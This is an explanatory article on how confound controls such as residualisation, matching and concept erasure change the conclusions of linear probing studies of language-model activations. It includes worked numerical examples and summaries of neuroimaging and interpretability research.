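# How the choice of control for confounds changes what neural probing experiments conclude

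## What a probe measures and how a confound enters

Probing tests what information a neural network carries in its internal computations. A researcher runs the network on inputs with known properties, records the numbers the network computes along the way, and trains a simple classifier to predict one of those properties from the numbers. If the classifier also succeeds on inputs it was not trained on, researchers usually conclude that the network represents the property.

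That conclusion can be wrong because inputs that differ in one property tend to differ in others. Logic puzzles from one exam and science questions from another require different kinds of reasoning, but they also differ in length, vocabulary and layout, and a classifier can use any of these to tell them apart. A confound is an unwanted difference of this kind, and a control is a procedure for ruling it out. Researchers use several controls that test somewhat different things, and the same data can pass one and fail another.

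*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words in older language systems. Probes are now a standard tool, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes their growing use as safety monitors for toxicity, truthfulness or deception.

### Activations and linear probes

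A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, has 40 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers each. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) recorded this model's activations at the last token of each prompt. This is a common choice because the model has processed the whole prompt only at that position.

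The position a probe reads from can decide the outcome. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six models for an internal difference between prompts framed as a test and prompts framed as real use. In five of them, the last-token readout worked best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, the readout separated the two kinds of prompt only in the first few layers and stayed near chance after that, so the study also reported a score averaged over all tokens for this model.

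A linear probe is a linear classifier (or a linear regression, if the property is a quantity) that a researcher trains on activations while the network itself stays frozen. For an activation h it computes

score = w · h + b,

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. With two classes, a positive score means one class and a negative score the other. The usual way to find w and b is logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability and adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible. The simplicity is deliberate. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which used such probes to tell clean contexts from contexts containing an error, gives the standard reason: a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy through complicated boundaries that correspond to no direction in the activations.

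A cruder method requires no fitting. The researcher subtracts the mean activation of one class from the mean activation of the other to get the difference-in-means direction. Projecting a new activation onto this direction gives a score, as with a trained probe. The method needs very little data. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its contrast directions from 16 pairs of prompts, where the prompts in each pair shared a task and differed only in framing.

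Trained probes and contrast directions can differ in geometry even when they classify almost equally well. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found such a difference when it compared the two on three kinds of medical failure in Llama-3.1-8B. In classifying the failures, the trained probes scored 51.2% and the contrast directions 51.5%, against 34.6% for a random control.

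A probe result also depends on how the researcher defines the property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, location in the model, dataset and definition of the feature. One of its examples is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues instead probed for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

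### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of inputs that the probe classifies correctly. It means little unless compared with the accuracy of guessing, which is 50% for two classes of equal size and 33.3% for three. Researchers also have to measure it on held-out data, meaning inputs not used in training, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred labels by memorising them. Such memorising was common in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026). Of its 1,272 probes, 591 ranked the right answer in their top ten guesses for at least 95% of training examples, but 426 of those 591 did so for fewer than 10% of test examples.

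Cross-validation uses every input for both training and testing. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into five parts and trains five probes, each on four of the parts, then scores each probe on the remaining part. Sahoo and colleagues had 750 prompts, so they trained each probe on 600 and tested it on the other 150.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off between the classes. It equals the probability that a random member of the positive class gets a higher score than a random member of the negative class, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A probe that ranks the inputs well but has a badly placed cut-off can have a high AUROC and poor accuracy.

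Testing a probe on a held-out fifth of the data does not remove a confound. If the prompts in one class are all longer than those in the other, the same is true in the held-out fifth, so a probe that detects only length will still score well. Data from another source may not share the confound. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts from the activations of Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model. One probe scored 98.8% on prompts from its training distribution but 7.5% on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful prompts. A misplaced classification threshold could explain part of this drop, and the drop does not show what the probe had learned to detect. But it is hard to argue, given this result, that the 98.8% measured harmfulness.

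### Confounds, true signal and confounded signal

A precise definition of a confound comes from neuroimaging, where researchers train classifiers on brain scans and call this decoding. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, define a confound as a variable that is not of primary interest, correlates with the target (the property to be decoded), and is encoded in the imaging data. A variable such as prompt length cannot help a probe if the activations don't encode it, and it cannot by itself raise the probe's score if it is unrelated to the target.

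Their running example is a classifier that predicts from an MRI scan whether a person is a man or a woman. Men have about 15% more intracranial volume on average, but there are also local differences, with some regions larger in women and others larger in men. A researcher who wants to explain differences in behaviour will probably care about the local ones. But the classifier may beat chance because of overall size, which differs mostly because men have larger bodies.

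Snoek and colleagues divide the decodable information into *true signal*, which is variance in the data that is related to the target but not to the confound, and *confounded signal*, which is variance related to both. An ordinary probe score combines the two kinds of signal.

What counts as a confound depends on the question, as Snoek and colleagues point out. Substance abuse is a confound in a study of schizophrenia, and the roles reverse in a study of substance abuse. In *Confounds in neuroimaging*, Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022) predicted grip strength from several kinds of brain scan and found that most of the predictive power vanished once they corrected for sex. They then made sex the target and strength the confound. Depending on the kind of scan, accuracy for sex was 68.0–93.3% before the correction and 57.3–69.3% after it.

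Whether a confound is a problem also depends on the purpose of the decoding. Hebart and Baker (2017) distinguish decoding for prediction from decoding for interpretation, and complain that researchers confuse the two. A confound can help someone who only wants accurate predictions, provided, as Snoek and colleagues add, that its link with the target also holds in the wider population. For example, a filter that detects malicious prompts by their vocabulary works until people phrase them differently, but it doesn't show whether the network represents malice.

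In language-model studies, the confound often comes from the dataset. Sahoo and colleagues took each of their three types of reasoning from a different benchmark, as is usual in the field, so type and benchmark coincided perfectly. More careful designs reduce confounding but don't eliminate it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* used the same underlying problem in its clean and corrupted contexts, but the corrupted value still differed in digits, units, magnitude or length. The study therefore also tested its probes on types of error excluded from their training.

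### What a probe result can support

Researchers have drawn conclusions of quite different strength from a good probe score. Belinkov notes that they use terms such as the "quality", "readability" and "extractability" of information, often without defining them. Separating three claims helps in choosing a control.

- **The information is present.** A linear classifier can predict the target from the activations better than chance. Held-out accuracy supports this claim, whatever the accuracy comes from.
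- **The information is present beyond the confound.** The activations contain true signal. Here the researcher needs a control, and a higher uncontrolled score is no substitute for one.
- **The model uses the information.** The model's output would change if the information were absent or different.

A probe's accuracy does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe separately, after the network, so the experiment leaves out the network's own task. To test for use, they have to change the activations and observe the effect on the network's behavior. In the studies he reviews, networks sometimes relied on the information a probe found and sometimes did not. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to alter activations, and the model got better at examples that test subject-verb agreement. Elazar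 and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech and found that losing a property with a high probe score could do little harm to the model's predictions.

Controls that test whether activations carry information beyond the confound fall into three families. Subtraction, also called residualisation, uses regression to estimate the part of each activation that the confound predicts and trains the probe on the remainder. Matching selects or constructs the data so that the confound has the same distribution in every class. Comparison leaves the activations and data unchanged and measures the probe's score against a simpler or deliberately uninformative baseline, such as a classifier that receives only the confound.

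### A numerical example

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. An artificial case that can be worked out by hand shows how little we can conclude from the score alone.

Suppose there are 1,000 prompts. The target y is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The format c is +1 for a numbered list and −1 for plain prose. Most of the harmful prompts happen to be lists:

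| | List (c = +1) | Prose (c = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (y = +1) | 400 | 100 |
| Harmless (y = −1) | 100 | 400 |

Both variables have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation is simply the average of y times c, which is (800 − 200)/1,000 = 0.6. The activation has a single feature,

x = a·y + b·c + noise,

where the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. The number a sets how strongly the feature encodes the target, and b how strongly it encodes the format. The probe predicts "harmful" when x is above zero, which by symmetry is the best cut-off.

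Take the case where the feature encodes format only, with a = 0 and b = 1. The sign of x then matches the format with probability 0.841, the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds −1. In the 800 prompts where format and target agree, the probe is therefore right 84.1% of the time. In the 200 where they disagree, it is right only when the noise misleads it about the format, 15.9% of the time. Overall accuracy is

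0.8 × 0.841 + 0.2 × 0.159 ≈ 0.70.

The same reasoning gives a general formula, 0.8·Φ(a + b) + 0.2·Φ(a − b), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The results for three versions of the network are below.

| What the feature encodes | a | b | Uncontrolled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0 | 1 | 70% |
| Target only | 1 | 0 | 84% |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 88% |

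These are expected values, and a single sample of 1,000 prompts would typically land within a point or two of them.

The format-only feature does not encode harm at all, yet the probe reaches 70% accuracy, 20 points above chance. A feature that encoded only harm, but weakly (a ≈ 0.54), would give the same accuracy, so a researcher cannot conclude from 70% that the feature encodes format. Adding a strong encoding of format to a strong encoding of harm raises accuracy only from 84% to 88%, so a researcher who sees 88% cannot tell how strongly the feature encodes format.

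The difference-in-means direction has the same problem. The average of c is 0.6 among harmful prompts and −0.6 among harmless ones, so the class means of x differ by 2a + 1.2b. For the format-only feature, this difference is 1.2 and is due entirely to format.

Correlations do not reveal the source either. The target-only feature still correlates with format, at 0.42, because harmful prompts tend to be lists. By Snoek and colleagues' definition, this shared variance belongs to the confounded signal, even though format has had no effect on the feature. A control that removes everything predictable from format will also remove some of the target.

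### The empirical p-value

Comparison with a null, a deliberately uninformative version of the experiment, needs a rule for deciding when the real result stands out. Most studies use the empirical p-value. The researcher runs the null N times, for instance with freshly shuffled labels each time, counts the k null runs that match or beat the real result, and computes

p = (k + 1)/(N + 1).

If the real result comes from the same distribution as the N null results, it is equally likely to hold any of the N + 1 ranks, so the chance that k or fewer null results exceed it is (k + 1)/(N + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010) derive this in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* and warn against the more intuitive k/N, which produces too many false positives. For example, a researcher with 20 null runs who rejects the null hypothesis whenever k/N is at most 0.05 will be wrong in 2 of 21 cases where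 there is no effect, or 9.5%, nearly double the intended 5%.

With N null runs, p therefore cannot be lower than 1/(N + 1), even if none of them comes near the real result. For 20 null runs the minimum is 1/21, about 0.048, which is just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one null run does as well as the real one, p rises to 2/21, about 0.095. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 null runs. Sahoo and colleagues used 20 random directions as the null for a steering experiment, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. Their p of 0.286 is 6/21, so five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the direction under test.

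A low p-value is evidence only against the null hypothesis that was tested. Shuffling the labels breaks the link between activations and target, but also the link between confound and target. In the numerical example, shuffled labels would give accuracies around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and the format-only feature at 70% would beat all of them. In a real experiment, Sahoo and colleagues tested their probe for types of reasoning, which had reached 100% accuracy, against 5,000 shuffles and obtained p < 0.0002, the lowest value that 5,000 shuffles allow. A probe that had learned only to recognise the three benchmarks would have given the same p-value.

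## Residualisation: subtracting what the confound predicts

Residualisation uses a regression to predict the activation from the confound, whereas a probe takes the activation as its input. The standard version of this regression does not use the target.

For each dimension j of the activation, the researcher fits

h_j = α_j + β_j·c + e_j

by least squares, usually on the training prompts only, and then replaces h_j in every prompt with the residual

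h_j − α̂_j − β̂_j·c,

where the hats mark estimated values. A model with activations of 5,120 numbers needs 5,120 such regressions for each layer. If there are several confounds, each gets its own coefficient. The researcher then trains a new probe on the residuals.

When the confound has two values, residualisation amounts to subtracting group means, as Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confound-leakage*. It subtracts the mean activation of the numbered lists from each list's activation, and the mean activation of the prose prompts from each prose prompt's activation. Afterwards the two formats have the same mean in every dimension.

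Regression removes only the confounds that the researcher has measured, and a poor choice of variables can increase a confound's effect. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) applied the same operation to the scores of a reward model, a network that rates the quality of answers, rather than to activations. For each of 353 programming problems, they had a correct and a buggy solution, each with and without comments, so that comments were equally common in correct and buggy code. Adding comments raised the score by 0.083 for correct code and 0.154 for buggy code. Regressing out a set of format features changed these effects to −0.041 and 0.035, neither distinguishable from zero, and changed the gap between correct and buggy code by at most 0.003. But regressing out length alone increased the effects of comments to 0.62 and 0.68. The reward model gave higher scores for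 explanatory text at the head of a function and lower scores for a bare comment line, and no single measure of length captures both.

### What the subtraction costs

In the numerical example, the feature was x = a·y + b·c + noise, where y is harmfulness, c is format, and the two correlate at r = 0.6. A regression of x on c has the slope a·r + b, so the residual is

x − (a·r + b)·c = a·(y − r·c) + noise.

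Residualisation completely removes b, the feature's encoding of format, but it also leaves the term −a·r·c in the residual. Most lists are harmful, so the mean activation of the lists contains some harmfulness, and the researcher subtracts that as well. Among harmful prompts c has mean r, so the mean residual is a·(1 − r²), and among harmless prompts it is −a·(1 − r²). For a feature that carries only the target, the difference between the class means therefore falls from 2a to 2a·(1 − r²). The feature loses a share r² of its class difference, here 36%, although format never influenced it.

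Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, give a general formula for the loss. The part of the covariance between feature and target that goes with the confound is

Cov(x, c)·Cov(y, c)/Var(c).

In the example this equals b·r + a·r², where b·r is the contribution of format, which the researcher wants to remove, and a·r² is the target's own contribution. Chaibub Neto and colleagues derive the formula for a permutation test that shuffles labels among people with the same value of the confound. They warn that this test overstates the confound's influence because of the a·r² term.

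Harmful lists now have a mean residual of 0.4a and harmful prose prompts have one of 1.6a, so the probe's accuracy, calculated as before, is 0.8·Φ(0.4a) + 0.2·Φ(1.6a). The last column of the table is for a variant of the method, described below.

| What the feature encodes | Uncontrolled | Residualised | Residualised with the target in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 70% | 50% | 50% |
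| Target only | 84% | 71% | 84% |
| Both | 88% | 71% | 84% |

Residualisation reduces accuracy on the format-only feature to chance, as it should. It also correctly gives the same accuracy for the other two networks, which encode harmfulness equally strongly. But accuracy on the pure target feature drops by 13 points, even though none of the probe's original success was due to format. A fall in accuracy after residualisation is therefore poor evidence that the original probe relied on the confound. Accuracy that stays above chance is better evidence that the activations carry something more than the confound, as long as the probe is linear and the confound is not itself an effect of the activations.

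The drop in accuracy also depends on the noise. With a = 5, the target-only feature would fall from almost 100% to 98%, because even 64% of a very large class difference separates the classes well. Residualisation removes the same fraction, r², of the class difference in both cases.

### When confound and target nearly coincide

The correlation r between confound and target determines whether subtraction helps or harms. The next table varies r for the feature that encodes both (a = b = 1).

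| Correlation r | Class difference of the target kept | Uncontrolled accuracy | Residualised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 74% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 81% | 81% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 88% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 93% | 62% |
| 1 | 0% | 98% | 50% |

At r = 0, format is only noise, and removing it improves the probe. As r grows, format becomes a useful clue for the uncontrolled probe, while the subtraction removes more of the target. At r = 1, harmfulness and format are the same variable, so y − r·c is zero for every prompt and the probe scores 50% on all three networks. It would score 50% on any network, so the result is not evidence about what these three represent. Regressing benchmark identity out of Sahoo and colleagues' activations would have the same problem, because each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark.

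Weon and Kang found the same reversal in a simulation with 4,000 cases at each level of correlation. They built a score from a quality to be measured, an artefact with weight 1.2, and noise. Regressing out the artefact raised the score's AUROC for the true quality from 0.783 to 0.951 when quality and artefact were uncorrelated, but lowered it from 0.933 to 0.737 when their correlation was 0.8. At every correlation the adjusted score no longer predicted the artefact, so a check that the confound was gone would have passed in both cases.

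They also tested this on real text, using three language models that were good at judging code. Without editing any solutions, they varied which ones entered the sample until the correct ones were mostly commented and the buggy ones mostly uncommented. The judges' raw performance stayed flat. When format and correctness were uncorrelated, the adjustment made no difference, but when they were perfectly correlated, it lowered the rate at which the judges preferred the correct solution by 0.27 to 0.33. The share of variance in the scores that format could predict rose from 0.000 to as much as 0.714, although these judges had shown no dependence on format in the balanced sample. A researcher who used that share to decide whether to apply the adjustment would therefore have applied it where it reduced measured performance most.

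### Leaving the target in the regression

The loss of r² comes from a regression in which format gets the credit for harmfulness. An obvious remedy is to give harmfulness its own coefficient:

h_j = α_j + γ_j·y + β_j·c + e_j.

The researcher then subtracts only β̂_j·c. With enough data, γ_j approaches a and β_j approaches b, leaving a·y + noise. The format-only feature still falls to 50%, and the other two give 84%, the accuracy of a feature that carries only the target. At r = 1 the method fails, because the data determine only the sum of the two coefficients.

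The drawback is that the labels now influence the correction. If the regression includes the held-out prompts, their labels affect the data used to test the probe. Label information can leak even when the researcher fits the regression to training prompts alone, because the coefficients are estimates and their errors depend on the labels.

Suppose the activations are pure noise with 5,120 independent dimensions, and the researcher has 600 training prompts with r = 0.6. The true format coefficients are then all zero, so subtracting the estimated format effect adds format information to activations that had none. Because y and c are positively correlated, an error that makes β̂_j too low tends to make γ̂_j too high. The class difference in the corrected training data therefore points in the same direction as the added format information. If a difference-in-means classifier were trained on these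 data, its output would match the format of about 99% of held-out prompts, and so would be correct about harmfulness for about 79% of them. With 50 dimensions, accuracy on harmfulness would be about 55%. Ordinary residualisation, fitted to the same training prompts, would leave it at 50%.

Real activations have strongly correlated dimensions, so the leak would usually be smaller than in the case with 5,120 dimensions, but it is still a practical concern. Hamdan and colleagues cite Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2016), who found that genomics methods that remove differences between laboratory batches while retaining differences between groups can exaggerate confidence in the group differences.

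### Residual effect and direct effect

Instead of changing the activations, a researcher can give the probe the confound as an additional input,

score = w · h + v·c + b₀,

and look at the weights w. In the example, the best such probe has weight 2a on the feature x, whatever b is. So the weight is 0 for the format-only feature and 2 for the others, and the target-only feature pays no penalty for its correlation with format.

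Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, develop this approach for networks that predict medical outcomes from images. They distinguish two quantities that a control might be meant to estimate. The *direct effect* is the contribution f(h) of the input to the prediction in a model that also contains the confound. The *residual effect* is what remains of f(h) after subtracting its average among cases with the same value of the confound:

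residual effect = f(h) − E[f(h) | c].

The direct effect includes variation in the activations that is associated with the confound, while the residual effect excludes it. One example is predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans, with sex as the confound. Sex is associated with drinking for social reasons, so a network that can infer sex from a scan will assign a higher risk to any male-looking brain. This is omitted variable bias, because without the confound in the model, the image's estimated effect includes the confound's own association with the outcome. But if sex also affects brain structure, and that structure is related to misuse, the direct effect keeps this pathway and the residual effect discards it. Which effect is preferable depends on the research question.

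Pfeuffer and colleagues also prove that training a model without the confound and then regressing the confound out of its predictions leaves part of the bias. The adjusted predictions are uncorrelated with the confound, but they come from the wrong weights, so the researcher has to retrain the probe on the residuals. In ordinary linear regression, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem guarantees that retraining on residuals gives the same weights w as the joint model. The two approaches then differ only in whether the researcher applies these weights to the residuals, which gives the residual effect, or to the original activations, which gives the direct effect. With logistic regression or a penalty on large weights, the two sets of weights are only roughly equal.

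Pfeuffer and colleagues tested the joint approach by resampling brain scans so that age became a strong confound in the training data. On a test set without this confound, the AUROC of a network with no control for age fell from about 0.70 to about 0.62. Refitting the network's last layer with age as an extra input recovered most of the difference, but only when they refitted it on data not used to train the network.

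In their simulations, the method's estimate of the direct effect did not converge when the input revealed the confound perfectly, while the residual effect was unaffected. This matters for language models because their activations often encode properties such as prompt format almost perfectly. If some direction in h reproduces c, the researcher can move weight from c to that direction without changing any prediction, so the data cannot determine how much of the score belongs to the activations.

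### Confounds that are consequences of the target

Residualisation uses the same algebra whether the dataset happened to pair harmful requests with lists or people who make harmful requests prefer lists. In the first case, the association is an accident of sampling. In the second, the format is a consequence of the target, so the subtraction may remove a real part of the target. Suppose a researcher probes for a model's uncertainty and treats the number of hedging words as a confound. Uncertainty causes the hedging, so regressing out the word count removes some of the uncertainty.

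Weon and Kang ran into this problem with a model that scores whether a sentence answers a question. The model tends to give high scores to sentences that share words with the question, which looks superficial, although sentences that answer a question do tend to share words with it. On 8,000 candidate sentences from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension questions, subtracting word overlap and other surface features reduced the score's AUROC from 0.932 to 0.836. The same subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.882 on the sentences that a predictor using only surface features had misclassified. Weon and Kang caution that selecting sentences by these errors favours subtraction from the outset. They regard word overlap as a borderline case and argue that no statistic computed from observational data can settle whether a surface feature belongs to the quality being measured. A researcher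 has to decide that from knowledge of how the data were produced, or from an experiment that changes the feature while keeping the label fixed.

A worse case is a variable that depends on both the target and the activations, called a collider. The length of the model's answer could be one, since it depends on the prompt and on the model's internal state. Take a feature x that is pure noise with variance 1 and has no relation to the target y, and let the supposed confound be c = x + y. The regression of x on c has slope ½, so the residual is

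x − ½(x + y) = ½(x − y).

A linear probe on this residual predicts y with 84% accuracy, even though x contained no information about y. The subtraction added that information to the residual. Regressing out anything measured from the model's output is therefore risky when the probed activations helped produce that output.

### The link to concept erasure

Concept erasure edits activations so that a linear classifier can no longer predict a chosen variable from them. Researchers use it mainly to remove sensitive attributes such as gender, or to see how a model behaves without a concept. Residualisation also edits activations this way, with the confound as the chosen variable.

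An early method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats this until no linear classifier succeeds. However, each classifier may use a direction that encodes something else. Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trained networks whose internal representation did not contain a certain concept and then probed for it. The probe's accuracy was about 50% when the concept and the main task were uncorrelated, but rose with the correlation because the probe used the main task's features. With such a probe, INLP would remove those features rather than the concept.

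Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated search with a formula. They proved that the following conditions are equivalent:

- every class of the concept has the same mean activation;
- every dimension of the activation has zero covariance with the concept;
- no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function, including the one used in logistic regression.

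The main step of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. A linear predictor's average score for a class is its score at the class mean. If all the class means are equal, every class gets the same average score, so a constant prediction does at least as well as the linear predictor.

Residualisation on a two-valued confound equalises the group means and therefore satisfies these conditions. A linear probe retrained to detect the format of the prompts would achieve no lower loss than a constant guess. However, a linear boundary can still classify well if the groups' distributions have different shapes. For example, if 90% of one group lies at −1 and 10% at +9, and the other group is the mirror image, both have mean 0. Logistic regression would assign the feature no weight, but a cut-off at zero would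 classify 90% of cases correctly. A curved boundary can use even more such differences in shape.

EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* shows that, if the concept label of every input is known, the smallest possible edit that removes all linear information about the concept is to regress the activations on the labels and keep the residuals, shifted to preserve the overall mean. For two groups of equal size, this moves each activation towards the other group by half the difference between the group means.

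Once fitted, standard LEACE doesn't use labels, so it has to apply the same transformation to every activation. For a two-valued concept, it removes one direction. The activation in the numerical example has only one dimension, so LEACE would erase the entire feature and leave the probe at 50%, even in the target-only network, where residualisation leaves it at 71%. With thousands of dimensions, losing one direction may matter little unless the target lies mainly along it.

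Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to limit this damage. Their method, SPLICE, removes the same direction but adjusts the rest of the activation to preserve the activation's covariance with the target. However, they prove that all projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions if the researcher retrains a linear classifier without a penalty on its weights, so SPLICE has no advantage in a probing study of that kind. It can help when the classifier does have a penalty, or when the model's own fixed layers read the edited activations. The theorem does not cover the regression with the target included, because that method uses each prompt's confound value and is not a projection of the activations.

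### Confound-leakage

Subtracting a group mean requires knowing which group a prompt belongs to. The residual therefore depends on the confound in a new way, and a nonlinear classifier may be able to infer the group from the residual. Hamdan and colleagues call this confound-leakage.

They demonstrated it with the strongest possible confound, the target itself. A decision tree of depth two, which makes at most two yes-or-no splits before each prediction, used financial and socioeconomic data to predict whether a bank's customers would take out a term deposit. Using linear regression to subtract what the target predicts from each feature should have removed everything useful, but the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.98. The features had hardly changed, with a median correlation of 0.99 between the original and corrected versions.

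Such a rise could be legitimate, because removing a confound can uncover a signal that it had masked, as happens at r = 0 in the sweep above. To rule this out, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature across customers, which removed any relation to the target, and then repeated the correction. The shuffled features gave an AUROC of 0.48, about chance, without the correction and 0.99 with it, so the improvement must have come entirely from the correction.

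Leakage was common but appeared only with nonlinear methods. Across ten benchmark datasets, removing the target as a confound improved random forests on seven, decision trees on eight, nonlinear support vector machines on five, and small neural networks on seven. Logistic regression got worse, as expected. Hamdan and colleagues found no evidence of leakage in other linear methods but do not rule it out. Weaker confounds, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.8 with the target, produced signs of leakage on five of the ten datasets.

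Subtraction can leak the confound when a feature takes only a few values. Suppose a feature is either 0 or 1 and has mean 0.50 among lists and 0.52 among prose prompts. After the subtraction, lists have the values −0.50 and 0.50, and prose prompts have −0.52 and 0.48, so each value identifies the format. A decision tree can separate the formats by placing cut-offs between these values, but a single linear cut-off cannot, because the two formats alternate along the line. In a simulation, Hamdan and colleagues started with a binary feature perfectly balanced between the groups, which did not leak. Swapping two of its values in each fold raised the AUROC after correction to 1.00.

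Continuous features can leak information through the shape of their distributions. If one group has a single narrow peak and the other has two, equalising the means moves the narrow peak into the gap between the other group's peaks, where a classifier with several cut-offs can isolate it. Small differences like this add up over many features. With 100 skewed features unrelated to the outcome, a random forest explained 23% of the outcome's variance after the correction, but with normally distributed features it explained none.

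Both conditions, many features and skewed distributions, can occur in practice. Hamdan and colleagues used 6,016 measurements of speech, about as many as a large model's activation has dimensions, to distinguish people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from people without it, in a sample of 126. A random forest had an AUROC of 0.71. Regressing out depression, which correlated with the diagnosis at 0.61, raised it to 0.91. Shuffled features still gave 0.84, so a clinician relying on the adjusted model would largely be diagnosing depression.

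Other studies found that information about the confound survives in nonlinear form. Chaibub Neto and colleagues trained random forests to recognise Parkinson's disease from smartphone data and regressed age out of the features, but the predictions were still related to age among people with the same diagnosis. Weon and Kang used a nonlinear classifier to recover surface information from a score on a language-inference dataset, and found that linear removal raised the classifier's performance from 0.581 to 0.827. EleutherAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, deep networks often extracted the erased concept better when trained on residualised data than on the original data. Standard LEACE cannot add information in this way, because its transformation does not depend on the label.

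A researcher who residualises activations and then trains a small neural network as the probe therefore cannot treat above-chance accuracy as evidence of the target, because the probe may have reconstructed the confound. An increase in accuracy after the correction suggests this leakage, but leakage can also occur when accuracy falls overall. The shuffling test is more informative. The researcher keeps each prompt's target and confound together, shuffles the activations across prompts, and repeats the correction and the training. This test would also reveal the leak that arises when the regression includes the target. Shuffling only the labels would miss that leak, because doing so destroys the correlation between target and confound that the leak depends on.

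Passing the test does not rule out leakage. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, the correction raised the explained variance from 29% to 42% even though the feature and outcome were related only through the confound. Ordinary shuffling did not detect the leak because it mixed the groups, and the leak depended on the feature having a different distribution in each group. When Hamdan and colleagues shuffled only within groups, the increase reappeared.

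## Matching: making the confound equal across classes

Matching balances the confound across classes by changing the data, and leaves the activations as they are. If half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones are numbered lists, knowing a prompt's format does not help predict whether it is harmful. There are three common ways to match a dataset.

**Paired stimuli** are inputs written so that the two members of a pair differ in the target and agree in as much else as possible, such as wording, length and layout. They take effort to write and are less natural, since inputs built from templates cover a narrow range of language. Anything else that changes along with the target remains unmatched. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts such as "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", where the right continuation is "Jane".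 In the partner prompt the two women swap roles, so both prompts contain the same words and only their order marks the answer. Yet a linear probe on the language model Pythia-6.9B predicted which name was right with an accuracy of 0.928 before the model was trained, because even random weights preserve enough of the word order for a probe to use.

**Subsampling** discards inputs from an existing dataset until the confound is balanced across classes. The inputs stay natural, but there are fewer of them, and the classes match only on variables the researcher measured. Snoek and colleagues found that subsampling can bias accuracy upwards. A balanced dataset can also become unbalanced when cross-validation splits it.

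**Matched controls** keep all the data and add an artificial control class as a null. The researcher sorts the inputs into bins (ranges or categories of the confound) and forms the control class by drawing random inputs from each bin in the same numbers as the real class. If the harmful class has 400 lists and 100 prose prompts, so does the control class, but its inputs are drawn without regard to harmfulness. A probe that detects only format scores equally well on both classes. This method measures the probe's margin over the control, not a corrected accuracy, and it does not control for properties other than the binned confound that members of the real class share.

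### The numerical example with matched data

In the numerical example, the smallest cells are harmful prose and harmless lists, with 100 prompts each. A researcher who subsamples to equal cells can therefore keep 100 prompts per cell, or 400 of the 1,000. Harmfulness and format are now uncorrelated, and the probe's accuracy is

½·Φ(a + b) + ½·Φ(a − b).

The last column below gives the accuracy for a matched control class of 400 random lists and 100 random prose prompts.

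| What the feature encodes | Uncontrolled | Residualised | Matched subset | Matched control class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 70% | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| Target only | 84% | 71% | 84% | 62% |
| Both | 88% | 71% | 74% | 73% |

Matching and residualisation give the same result for the format-only feature because it has no target signal, and format does not predict the class after either procedure. They give different results for the target-only feature because residualisation subtracts the average harmfulness of lists, while lists in the matched subset are no more harmful than prose.

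For the feature that encodes both, the two results are close, at 74% and 71%. Residualisation removes the encoding of format, but also 36% of the class difference. Matching keeps the whole class difference but leaves the encoding of format in as noise. Residualising the matched prompts gives 84%, because with r = 0 the subtraction removes none of the class difference. In a real network, another dimension of the activation might record the format exactly. A probe trained on the matched prompts would then learn to subtract the format and would also reach 84%.

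The matched control works correctly for the format-only feature, which scores 70% on both the target and the control. The target-only feature scores 62% on the control class instead of 50%, because 68% of that class's members are harmful. The 22-point margin therefore understates how much information the feature carries. Chaibub Neto and colleagues' permutation test has the same problem.

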